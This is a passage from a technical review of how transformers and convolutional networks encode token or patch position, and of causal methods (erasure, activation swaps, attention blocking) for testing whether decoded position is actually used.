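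Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model uses the positional information it has acquired. The shuffling result shows that its predictions depend on word order, but shuffling also breaks up phrases, so a model that tracked only which word followed which would do worse too. A stricter test would keep the text the same and change the index that the probe reads from the activations.

### Variance that shrinks with position

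A causal mask could let a network work out each token's index. Suppose one head attends equally to all visible tokens, and its value is 1 for a special start marker and 0 for every other token. The head's output at the i-th token is then 1/i, from which later layers can work out i. This requires a start marker and a head that has learned to recognise it.

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, fed random vectors to a transformer with random, frozen weights and no positional encoding. A probe could still predict each vector's position in the sequence, and its accuracy rose as they added layers.

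Their explanation begins with an average. Suppose that the i-th token attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, and that the values v₁ to vᵢ are independent, with mean zero and variance σ² in each entry. The attention output is

oᵢ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vᵢ) / i

The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a quantity by i divides its variance by i², so

Var(oᵢ) = iσ² / i² = σ² / i

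The output's variance is σ²/4 at position 4 and σ²/100 at position 100, which is 25 times smaller. Between positions 100 and 101, the variance falls by only about 1%.

A network has to estimate this variance from a single vector. If the vector has 768 independent, normally distributed entries, the typical error of the estimate is √(2/768), or about 5%. That is small enough to distinguish position 4 from position 5, but at position 100 it leaves an uncertainty of about five places either way. Chi and colleagues use the curve's flattening to explain why Haviv and colleagues' probe became less accurate later in the sequence.

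The derivation assumes nearly uniform attention, which the usual starting weights produce. In a network with width d = 768, 12 heads and weights drawn with standard deviation s = 0.02, the scaled attention scores have a variance of d²s⁴/12 ≈ 0.0079. Scores typically differ from their mean by about 0.09, which changes an attention weight by about 9%.

The position signal also survives layer normalization, even though this step rescales every vector to a standard size. Chi and colleagues point out that the network rescales the sum of the token's own vector and the attention output, which preserves the proportions of the two. With their settings, the token's vector has a variance of 0.0004 and the attention output has a variance of about 0.094/i at position i, so attention supplies 98% of the variance at position 4, 70% at position 100 and 32% at position 500. Because the attention output is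 stronger in some dimensions than in others, a classifier can detect this change even after the rescaling.

The same reasoning explains why masked language models fail without a positional encoding. Every token averages over the whole sequence, so the variance is the same at every position.

Training might have removed the effect, so Chi and colleagues also examined a fully trained model without positional encodings. In its lowest layer, attention was still spread widely and the variance still fell much as predicted. Higher layers did not match the prediction, perhaps because they rely more on meaning.

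Independence of the values is also a strong assumption for mazes. If the only tokens are "wall" and "open", each value takes one of two forms. The average of the values settles at a mixture of the two instead of shrinking towards zero, so its size is much less useful for working out the index.

### Similarity between neighbours

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, a 2025 study, proposes that position lies in the angles between vectors instead of their size. Under causal attention, the output at position 100 averages over the same tokens as the output at position 99, plus one more, so the two outputs point in nearly the same direction. The output at position 4 shares few tokens with either, so its direction tends to differ more.

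The simplified case above makes this exact. If the values are perpendicular to one another and have length one, the outputs at positions i and k, with i smaller than k, have a dot product of 1/k and lengths of 1/√i and 1/√k. The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

cos(oᵢ, oₖ) = √(i/k)

The cosine similarity is 0.995 for positions 99 and 100, and 0.2 for positions 4 and 100. Rescaling a vector does not change its direction, so layer normalization affects this signal less than it affects the variance.

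Both signals follow from the same average, and untrained networks show both clearly. To separate them, the 2025 study trained six-layer causal transformers without encodings on four tasks with strings of digits: addition, reversal, finding a digit's index, and working out how a string had been reordered. It then measured how well each signal preserved the order of the tokens. For similarity, the score is the proportion of cases in which the nearer of two earlier tokens has the more similar vector. The study applied the same calculation to the variances. Random vectors score about 0.5. Averaged over the four tasks, the trained models scored as follows:

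| Layer | Similarity | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Variance scores higher than similarity in the first layer, where Chi and colleagues' derivation applies most directly, and similarity scores higher from the second layer on. The scores may exaggerate the difference in the last layer, because variance that rises with position gets a low score even though a network could read position from it just as well.

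The probe results also favoured similarity. The study trained probes on strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on strings of 0 to 4, so that they could not rely on familiar tokens. In almost every layer, the most accurate predictions came from the cosine between a token's vector and the last token's vector. The comparison is not quite fair, because the cosine uses two vectors, one of them at a known position, while the variance uses only one. The probes also missed some of the information available to them. In untrained networks, the full vector gave the worst predictions, even though it contains everything needed to calculate the variance.

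The evidence counts against variance as the whole explanation in trained networks, and similarity doesn't fully account for the rest. In the 2025 study, neither signal predicted position perfectly, yet the models solved tasks that depend on position. The study also didn't test whether changing the size or direction of any vector changed the models' answers, so it doesn't show which signal the networks use.

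### Absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encoding is supposed to provide only relative position, but a causal mask accompanies it in most language models. If the attention score depends on nothing but the offset i−j, through some function f, the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = exp f(i−j) / Zᵢ

Zᵢ = exp f(0) + exp f(1) + … + exp f(i)

where the first token now has index 0. The numerator depends only on the offset, but the denominator gains a term with every further token. If a head has no preference for any distance, so that f = 0, the token at index 4 gives each visible token a weight of 1/5, while the token at index 99 gives each a weight of 1/100. If f instead drops by 1 with each step back, Z is 1 for the first token, 1.37 for the second and 1.50 for the third, and it never exceeds 1.59. The index then stops mattering after a few tokens.

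Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position enters attention in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. For each head they sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens and fitted two regressions. The baseline has a separate free parameter for every offset, so it captures anything that depends on the offset alone. The full model adds the two indices, i and j. The difference,

ΔR² = R²(full) − R²(baseline)

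is the share of the variation that absolute position explains and the offset cannot. They then removed the causal mask or disabled the rotation, without retraining, and measured again. To disable the rotation, they either left it out or shuffled its speeds among the dimensions.

| Model | Unchanged | No mask | No rotation | Shuffled speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0051 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 |
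| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0014 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0182 | 0.0022 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 |

Removing the mask lowers ΔR² to between 9% and 35% of its original value. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost part to the softmax denominator and the rest to the residual stream, whose vectors vary with position. Disabling the rotation raises ΔR² two- to threefold because, they argue, the rotation partly obscures this variation.

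Ruscio and colleagues state that the split relies on the two contributions adding up. This assumption could fail because removing the mask also changes the activations the network computes. As an indirect check, they argue that both ways of disabling the rotation should have nearly the same effect. That holds for Llama and Mistral but less well for Qwen, where ΔR² rises by a factor of 3.24 with one method and 2.42 with the other.

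The evidence for two sources is stronger than the evidence for the exact split between them, which other figures in the study make doubtful. For Llama, the study reports that between 50% and 70% of ΔR² remains in every layer when the mask is removed, but the average over all heads could not then be as low as 35%. The study also defines ΔR² on the scores before the softmax. The mask can't affect these scores in the first layer, since no attention has taken place yet, so all of ΔR² should remain there, not just 50% to 70%. The measurements may therefore include the softmax.

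The signal for absolute position is strongest at the start of the text. In Llama, ΔR² is 0.296 for the first five tokens, 0.080 for the next seven and 0.003 beyond index 200. We would expect this from the denominator, because adding one term changes a short sum more than a long one.

The residual stream also contains a fixed reference point. The token at index 0 can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text cannot affect its vector in any layer. Llama and Mistral begin every input with the same start marker, and Ruscio and colleagues tested eight prompts and found that the marker's vector was identical across them in each layer they measured. The vector is also about 14 times longer than a typical one. A fixed reference point can turn relative position into absolute position, because a token's offset from index 0 is its own index.

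When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the start marker's input vector in Llama with that of a random token, ΔR² for the first five tokens fell by 40%, from 0.115 to 0.068. However, they had removed the mask, which let the first token attend to the others and made its trajectory depend on them. The result may not hold with the mask in place, as it is in normal operation.

The study could not find the rest of the signal in any one place. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the direction that best predicts a token's index lowered ΔR² by 3%, and switching off the 52 heads that attend most strongly to the start marker lowered it by 8%. Switching off 52 random heads lowered it by 17%. The study also did not connect ΔR² to what the models write, so it shows where absolute position enters attention but not how it affects the output.

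### Counting words and characters

Tasks often require a position other than the sequence index. A word can consist of several tokens, so the fourth word of a sentence may end at the fourth token or the ninth. A model has to use the content of the text to determine which word a token belongs to.

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda looked for such a word index in GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had a fixed opening followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A linear classifier took the residual stream after layer 3 at each word's last token and predicted the word's place among the seven. It could often distinguish the second word from the third even when, in different prompts, both ended at the same sequence index, so it was not relying on that index alone. Its accuracy declined for later words.

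Nanda did this experiment in an afternoon and lists its weaknesses. The sequence index still correlated with the correct answer across the whole dataset. The classifier could also use whether a token begins with a space, because at a given index a one-token word is more likely to come late in the list. Nanda did not intervene on the classifier's directions, so the result shows at most that word index is decodable.

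*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, predicts line breaks in prose wrapped to a fixed width. Predicting a break requires the number of characters already on the current line, the line width, and the length of the next word. The input contains none of these numbers, but the model predicts the breaks reliably by the third line.

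A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. But Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve rather than a straight line, with six dimensions capturing 95% of the variance. Ten features from a method related to the sparse autoencoder follow this curve, each active over its own range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges widen as the count rises.

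The curve lets the model compare the current count with the width of earlier lines, which it must do to detect the end of a line. If both were numbers along a single direction, a dot product could only multiply them, and the product doesn't show whether they are close. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters remain, but several heads with different offsets can together distinguish the two cases.

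The character count comes from attention heads that use the last line break as a reference point. Each head attends mostly to the line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the tokens after the break. The head uses this pattern to estimate the number of tokens so far, multiplies that number by an average token length of about four characters, and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

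Gurnee and colleagues also showed that the model uses this count. Removing the count's subspace from an early layer greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. They compared this with removing random subspaces of the same size. In a more precise test, they took a line that had reached 42 characters and changed the activation x to

x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ꜀

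where μ꜀ is the average activation for a count of c. They did this in three early layers for the last two tokens, with the earlier token's count set to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues could also mislead the model by changing its input. In code diffs, "@@" marks a place where the line count may restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and those with a large effect mostly came from code.

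The character count becomes important gradually during training. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at a fixed width. Removing the subspace for the count had no effect early on, but did more damage as the curve took shape.

For a maze written as rows of characters, the number of characters since the last line break is in effect a column number. The study of line breaks therefore shows that a language model can compute one grid coordinate from text and use it. The study did not test whether a model does this when it reads a maze.

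Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone. They made little progress, partly because their probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent separately, and they learned what to look for only from the features.

### Zero padding in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same filter everywhere, so it would seem to have no access to absolute position. But a filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image, and most networks fill the missing places with zeros. Consider a blank row of seven cells, all with the value 1, and a filter that adds each cell to its two neighbours:

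| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
| 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

The input is uniform, but after three layers each cell's value indicates its distance from the nearest edge. A filter that weights a cell's left and right neighbours differently would also make the values differ between the two sides. Without padding, the row would shrink and its values would stay equal.

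Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet-152. They froze each network and trained a single convolutional layer, without padding, to turn its feature maps into a horizontal gradient, an image whose brightness depends only on the column. They scored the output by its rank correlation with the true gradient. The same layer applied directly to photographs scored 0.01, while the features of VGG16 gave 0.74 and those of ResNet-152 gave 0.93. All-black images worked at least as well as photographs, so the position information does not depend on objects in the picture.

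The score also rose with depth, from 0.10 at the first stage of VGG16 to 0.66 at the fifth, as expected if information spreads inwards from the edges. Later stages have more channels for the readout to use, but that doesn't explain the whole rise, because the fifth stage has the same number as the fourth and still scored higher.

When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the trained VGG16, its score fell from 0.74 to 0.38. The readout layer alone, applied to photographs, scored 0.01 without padding, 0.27 with one ring of zeros, and 0.40 with two. These results make padding a main source of position, but the remaining 0.38 suggests it may not be the only one. Unfamiliar activations could also account for part of VGG16's drop, as they could when a positional encoding is deleted after training.

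Islam and colleagues therefore also trained new networks with and without padding. On semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a category to every pixel, VGG16 scored 23.1% with padding and 12.3% without, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. This suggests that position is useful for the task, but padding also preserves the size of the feature maps and the detail near the edges, which may explain part of the difference. Position was also easier to read from a network trained on segmentation with padding than from the classifier, with a readout score of 0.98.

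In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared filling the border with zeros to reflecting the image, repeating its outermost pixels, and wrapping around to the opposite side. Zeros gave the network the most position information. They also found that leaving out padding affects performance across the whole image, not just near its border. Position information was useful for segmentation but potentially harmful for recognising textures, where the answer should not depend on location. Rotary vision transformers can also use image borders as anchors, as a later section describes.

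## How to test whether decoded position is used

To test whether a network uses the position that a probe reads, researchers can change as much as every token's position at the input or as little as a single feature. Broader changes are easier to make but disturb more besides position. Narrower changes work only if the researcher has found the right direction, connection or feature.

### Changing positions at the input

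The coarsest test changes only the positions that the encoding assigns to the input's contents. It is cleaner than shuffling the text before a chosen word, as Haviv and colleagues did, because the contents stay in place.

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, ran this test on models that answer questions about images. In these models, a vision transformer processes the image patches and passes the results to a language model. On a grid W patches wide, they replaced each patch's column w with W − 1 − w in the vision transformer's position code. If the grid is ten patches wide, a cup in column 2 gets the code for column 7 and a plate in column 7 gets the code for column 2, but the pixels stay in place. A model that uses this code to tell left from right should answer as if the image had been flipped horizontally.

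On left–right questions from the benchmark CV-Bench, three models did so in 84.3% to 93.2% of cases. Mirroring the position numbers inside the language model instead changed at most 2.8% of the answers. This result is weak evidence for one of the three models, Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model encodes columns with its slowest rotations, so mirroring the position numbers barely changes the angles.

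The high percentages need a control because these questions have only two options, so any disturbance that changes an answer also produces the flipped-image answer. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the columns at random. The shuffles changed many answers too, but the rate was 18.9 to 31.0 percentage points higher when a shuffle reversed the order of the two objects than when it didn't. This difference is better evidence of use than the 93.2%. Moving every column code by half the image's width also changed most answers, but it is a poor control because it reverses any two objects that lie half an image apart. With no edit, their code reproduced the original rotary encoding exactly.

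The same kind of test can also provide evidence that a model doesn't use position. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) gradually shifted the position codes of two entities in a text until they had traded places. If the language model had matched entities to their attributes by position alone, its answers would have switched completely, but they hardly changed.

### Erasing a decoded subspace

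The next test removes position from the activations. The standard procedure comes from research on grammar. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict a property, delete the directions it relies on, and train another classifier on what remains. They repeat this until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then run the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the network's accuracy falls, it may have been using the property.

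The method needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions, since removing enough directions of any kind lowers accuracy. The other gives the erased label back to the network as an extra input and retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that label is enough to explain the drop.

Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from BERT's 768-dimensional final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word. Without the erasure, BERT was correct about 94% of the time because the word was visible in the input.

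| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The part-of-speech result is good evidence of use, because random removal did far less harm. The start of a phrase was easy to decode, but erasing it did not reduce accuracy. The evidence is weaker for dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical role, though Elazar and colleagues count them among the important properties. Erasing them left only 30 of the 768 directions, and removing as many random ones did almost as much harm. When they hid the word from BERT, both removals gave an accuracy of 4.67%.

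Removing hundreds of directions is unnecessary. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average activation. To erase the row from a maze network's activations, for example, it is enough to make the average for row 0 equal to the average for row 1, and so on. The LEACE method does this with the smallest possible mean squared change:

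r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P projects onto the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Erasing seven row labels requires removing at most six directions. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while 20 rounds of the older procedure removed 360 and still left some part-of-speech information. The older procedure had its largest effect at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of erasure method can change which layer appears to matter.

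The guarantee covers only linear readouts. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 or −1 equally often for cells in the top row and 0 for all others. Both groups average 0, so LEACE leaves the entry unchanged, but squaring it identifies the top row. The guarantee also applies to the dataset as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with a stricter condition that must hold within each group of examples. An entry that rises with the row in open cells and falls by the same amount in walls can have no overall correlation with the row. LEACE would then keep it, and a network that distinguishes walls from open cells could still use it.

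### Swapping positions between tokens

Deletion also has a conceptual problem because every cell is in some row, so no input produces an activation with no row. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) compared deletion with replacement by editing BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, then checking the result with separately trained probes. Replacing one value with the other fully succeeded by this measure, with a completeness score of 1.0, while deletion using the same classifiers scored only about a third. Both left an unrelated property mostly intact. The comparison may understate how well deletion worked, because the probes were never trained on activations without a value and could have been inaccurate on them.

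A swap gives each token a position that occurs naturally. If P projects onto the decoded position subspace, two tokens trade positions as follows:

x₁′ = x₁ − Px₁ + Px₂

x₂′ = x₂ − Px₂ + Px₁

If a network uses the decoded position, swapping the position subspace of its activations between the exit at (1,2) and an open cell at (4,5) should make it plan a path to (4,5). Swapping a random subspace of equal rank should not have this effect, nor should swapping tokens irrelevant to the answer. Swapping between two mazes with the exit in the same place should change nothing.

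A successful swap is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy after deletion because the swap must change the answer to a specific, predicted one, while almost any damage lowers accuracy. If damage scattered the answers evenly over the other 48 cells of a 7×7 grid, only about 2% would land on the predicted cell. The swap's advantage shrinks as the number of possible answers falls, and it disappears when there are only two.

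A good test also separates position from other information in the swapped activation. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed a model three coloured squares and asked for the colour of one, identified by its place relative to another. They replaced the activation at the question's last token with one from a run with different colours and a different question. For example, the original answer might be red, for the first square, and the other run's answer black, for the third. The model should then answer blue, the colour of the third square in the original image, if the activation carries the square's place, or black if it carries the colour.

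In Qwen2-VL-7B, replacing the activation at any layer up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22 the answer followed the place, and from layer 23 on it copied the colour. Accuracy alone could not have distinguished the last two cases, because both answers, blue and black, are wrong.

Swapping a smaller part of the activations can show where the position information is. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) swapped only the part of two objects' attention keys that identifies their places, and the model then reported the other object's colour. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) swapped activations between an image and its mirror image. Most of the effect came from the tokens for the objects' names, and swapping activations at the same number of other tokens had little effect.

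### Blocking attention links

Researchers can stop one token from attending to another, just as a causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones. If the model uses information that the first token gets from the second, accuracy should fall. Blocking a random link should have little effect.

Blocking a random link is an imperfect control, though. When a link is blocked, the softmax rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If the blocked link had 98% of the weight, the others grow fiftyfold and the head's output becomes an average of tokens that normally contribute little. Blocking a random link with almost no weight does not have this side effect.

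Blocking also doesn't show what a link carries. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a digit of a number N written in base B. If D is the digit's place, counted from the right starting at 0, the answer is

⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Linear probes on the token for D predicted the quotient N/Bᴰ with an R² of 0.96, as if the network did the division there and sent the result to the output tokens. Blocking those tokens' attention to it lowered accuracy from 99.83% to 32.06%, which fits this account.

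They then left the link open but replaced its keys and values with those from a second prompt. When the second prompt differed only in N or only in B, no answer changed, even though the quotient was different. When it differed only in D, 99.84% of the answers became the second prompt's answer. The link therefore carried the digit's place. The quotient could be decoded at the token but did not reach the output through this link. Blocking the link alone would not have ruled out the possibility that it carried the quotient.

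Blocking attention and swapping positional information are more convincing tests when both have an effect in the same layers. In a language model that retrieves entities from a text, *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that blocking attention in layers 11 to 16 lowered accuracy from 98% to 37%, and that swapping positional information between entities worked in layers 12 to 19.

### Switching one feature on or off

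With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can edit a single feature. To change feature k from its current value fₖ to c, they add the difference along that feature's direction bₖ, the k-th column of the autoencoder's output matrix B:

x′ = x + (c − fₖ)bₖ

Setting c to 0 suppresses the feature. If one feature means "exit in row 2" and another means "exit in row 5", suppressing the first and activating the second should move the end of the path down three rows. The control is a feature that is active about as often and as strongly but is unrelated to position.

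Many experiments instead replace x with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction, which also discards whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. These experiments need a control run with the unedited reconstruction, because editing the feature did not cause any change that already appears there. A later section describes edits of this kind that add or remove connections in a maze.

### The bracket-sequence study

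*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) applies several of these tests to small networks whose task has a known solution. The networks predict the next symbol in sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the top of the stack. Depth is the number of open brackets, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Like a cell's place on a grid, a bracket's place in this structure differs from its sequence index.

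Each transformer had two layers, one attention head per layer, and a learned absolute encoding. The base task used 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10, and four harder versions went up to 40 types and a depth of 18. Accuracy on pairs at least 10 positions apart, the main measure, was 98.2% to 100% on the base task and above 99.8% on the harder ones.

Sharma and colleagues fitted linear probes for depth and distance to the output of the last layer. On the base task, the depth probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67, with an R² of 0.44. On the harder tasks, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89. For distance, the correlation was 0.35 but R² was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the mean, so the result is weak evidence that distance is decodable. On sequences longer or deeper than those used for fitting, R² was negative for both quantities.

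The top of the stack could be read from the attention weights without training a probe. On the harder tasks, over 98% of a closing bracket's second-layer attention went to its matching opening bracket, compared with less than 2% if attention were spread evenly. A probe on the last layer's output also identified the type of the top bracket with 100% accuracy.

Removing the depth direction from that output did not lower accuracy on the harder tasks at all. For distance on the base task, they removed subspaces of increasing rank and compared them with random ones:

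| Directions removed (of 64) | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 points | 30.1 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

The random subspaces did more harm than the decoded one at every rank, so the network's answers depended less on the distance directions than on random ones. By contrast, blocking the second-layer link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on the harder tasks by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link.

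Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find the step at which the network retrieves the type of the matching opening bracket. They changed that bracket's type so that the network output the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activation at the closing position, one stage at a time. Restoring it before the second layer's attention recovered no answers, and restoring it afterwards recovered all of them. They point out that the full recovery is automatic because the remaining steps repeat the original computation. The informative result is the lack of recovery before the attention step.

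These experiments show that removing the decoded depth direction from the last layer's output does not harm the choice of closing bracket, but the network may still use depth. The accuracy measure covers only matched pairs, whereas depth would also help predict that a bracket must close once a sequence reaches its maximum depth. The removal also came after attention had been computed. When Sharma and colleagues removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys instead, the attention weight on the correct partner fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses the decoded geometry. A comparison with random directions matters here too, because removing random directions from the residual stream was so harmful.

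### Why an edit can fail although position is used

The network may hold several copies of an object's position. Cui, Prakash and colleagues trained probes to read an object's position from its own image tokens, and the same probes worked on background tokens in strips aligned with the objects. Editing only the objects' tokens would leave the background copies intact. The researchers also found a second, weaker signal for the order of the objects, which is produced by the language model and can substitute for the visual signal when that is missing.

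Sharma and colleagues got a similar result when they trained four networks to match a verb to its subject. Blocking one second-layer link reduced three of them to chance. The fourth also carried the information through the first layer, and it failed only when they blocked both routes.

Later layers may also recompute what an earlier edit removed. After Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 5.7 to 12.7 points less accurate than usual. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations already modified by the earlier erasers. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69.

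An edit can also fail to remove the direction the network uses. Sharma and colleagues removed the decoded top-of-stack direction from the residual stream and saw only a small effect, which they interpret as evidence that the network uses this information in attention rather than in the stream. But the final residual stream determines the output, so it must contain whatever the network needs to choose the right bracket. More likely, the edit left enough of that information behind. Training a new probe after each edit would show whether the information is gone.

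### Why an edit can succeed although position is not used

Edits can push activations outside their normal range, where the network may behave in ways it never does otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Patching only one of the two coordinates would cause the same problem in a network that encodes rows around a circle.

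Grant and colleagues found that three common methods of editing activations, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, shift them away from the values that real inputs produce. A shift v to an activation x is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, meaning that W(x + v) = Wx for the next weight matrix W. But a shift can activate a normally silent pathway that happens to give the predicted answer, so a successful swap doesn't prove that the network normally uses the decoded position. Grant and colleagues mention experiments that multiply a feature by up to 15. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping edited values within the range seen in real inputs and reporting how far the edited activations lie from natural ones.

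The other danger is removing something else along with position. If most exits are in the bottom row, the directions that predict the row will partly predict the exit, and a network that loses them may fail because it can no longer find the exit. How much else is removed depends on the erasure method. In the LLaMA-7B experiment, an older method with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24 bits per byte, compared with 1.73 for the newer one, so the older method alone would have exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech. Running probes for walls, exits and other contents before and after the edit can reveal what else was removed.

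### What each combination of results justifies

| Probe for position | Intervention | Justified conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Beats its baselines | A swap moves the answer to the predicted place, and control swaps do not | The network uses position at that layer for that task. |
| Beats its baselines | Erasure does much more harm than removing a random subspace of equal rank, and other contents remain readable | The network uses something in the erased subspace, probably position. |
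| Beats its baselines | Erasure and random removal do similar harm | The result says nothing about whether the network uses position. |
| Beats its baselines | Erasure has no effect, but a new probe can still read position there or in a later layer | The edit was incomplete or the network recomputed position, so use remains open. |
| Beats its baselines | Erasure at every layer has no effect, and neither linear nor nonlinear probes can read position afterwards | The network does not need position for the behaviour measured. |
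| Beats its baselines | Blocking a link does great harm, but swapping position through it changes nothing | The link matters, but probably for something other than position. |
| No better than its baselines | Changing the positions at the input moves the answer to the predicted place | The network uses position, in a form or at a layer that the probe missed. |
| No better than its baselines | No edit has any effect | There is no evidence of use, though other layers and tokens may still matter. |

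## Stored and recomputed position in vision transformers

A learned encoding supplies position once, at the input, whereas rotary encoding supplies it again in every layer. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained models differ as a result. They decoded position from both kinds of model, removed it partway through the network, and checked whether it returned in later layers.

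The main comparison covers four public models with a learned encoding, four rotary models, and one hybrid with both. Each model cuts an image into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches and has 12 layers, numbered here from 0. Unless stated otherwise, the results below describe the residual stream as it enters a layer.

### Similarity, distance and shuffled patches

A probe can show that each patch has a recognisable code, but not that neighbouring patches have similar codes. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, an earlier study by the same first author, introduced a measure of this similarity, the spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC):

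SSDC = ρ(Sᵢⱼ, −Dᵢⱼ)

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between the activations of patches i and j, Dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between them along rows and columns, and ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two quantities order the pairs of patches. SSDC is near 1 if closer patches are consistently more similar, and near 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance.

Neighbouring patches in a photograph often look alike, so a network without positional information can still have a high SSDC. Mannes found values of 0.57 to 0.64 in untrained models without a positional encoding. To remove this effect, Mannes shuffled the patches after the model had turned them into vectors but kept the positional encodings in their original order, so a patch of sky may receive the code for the bottom row.

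Take a row of four patches, two of sky followed by two of grass, and a network that represents only content. Patches of the same kind have a similarity of 0.9 and all others 0.1. Shuffling produces three patterns equally often:

| Pattern (or the same with sky and grass exchanged) | SSDC |
|---|---|
| sky, sky, grass, grass | 0.67 |
| sky, grass, sky, grass | −0.45 |
| sky, grass, grass, sky | −0.22 |

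SSDC is 0.67 for the original image but averages 0 over all shuffles. If the activations depended only on position, and similarity fell with every step of distance, SSDC would be 1 for the original image and for every shuffle. All SSDC values below come from shuffled images.

SSDC and a position probe can also give different results. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the table of position vectors in each model that used a learned encoding, so that every place on the grid still had its own fixed vector but neighbours no longer had similar ones. A linear probe identified the exact place at least 99.9% of the time, while SSDC fell to 0.01 or below.

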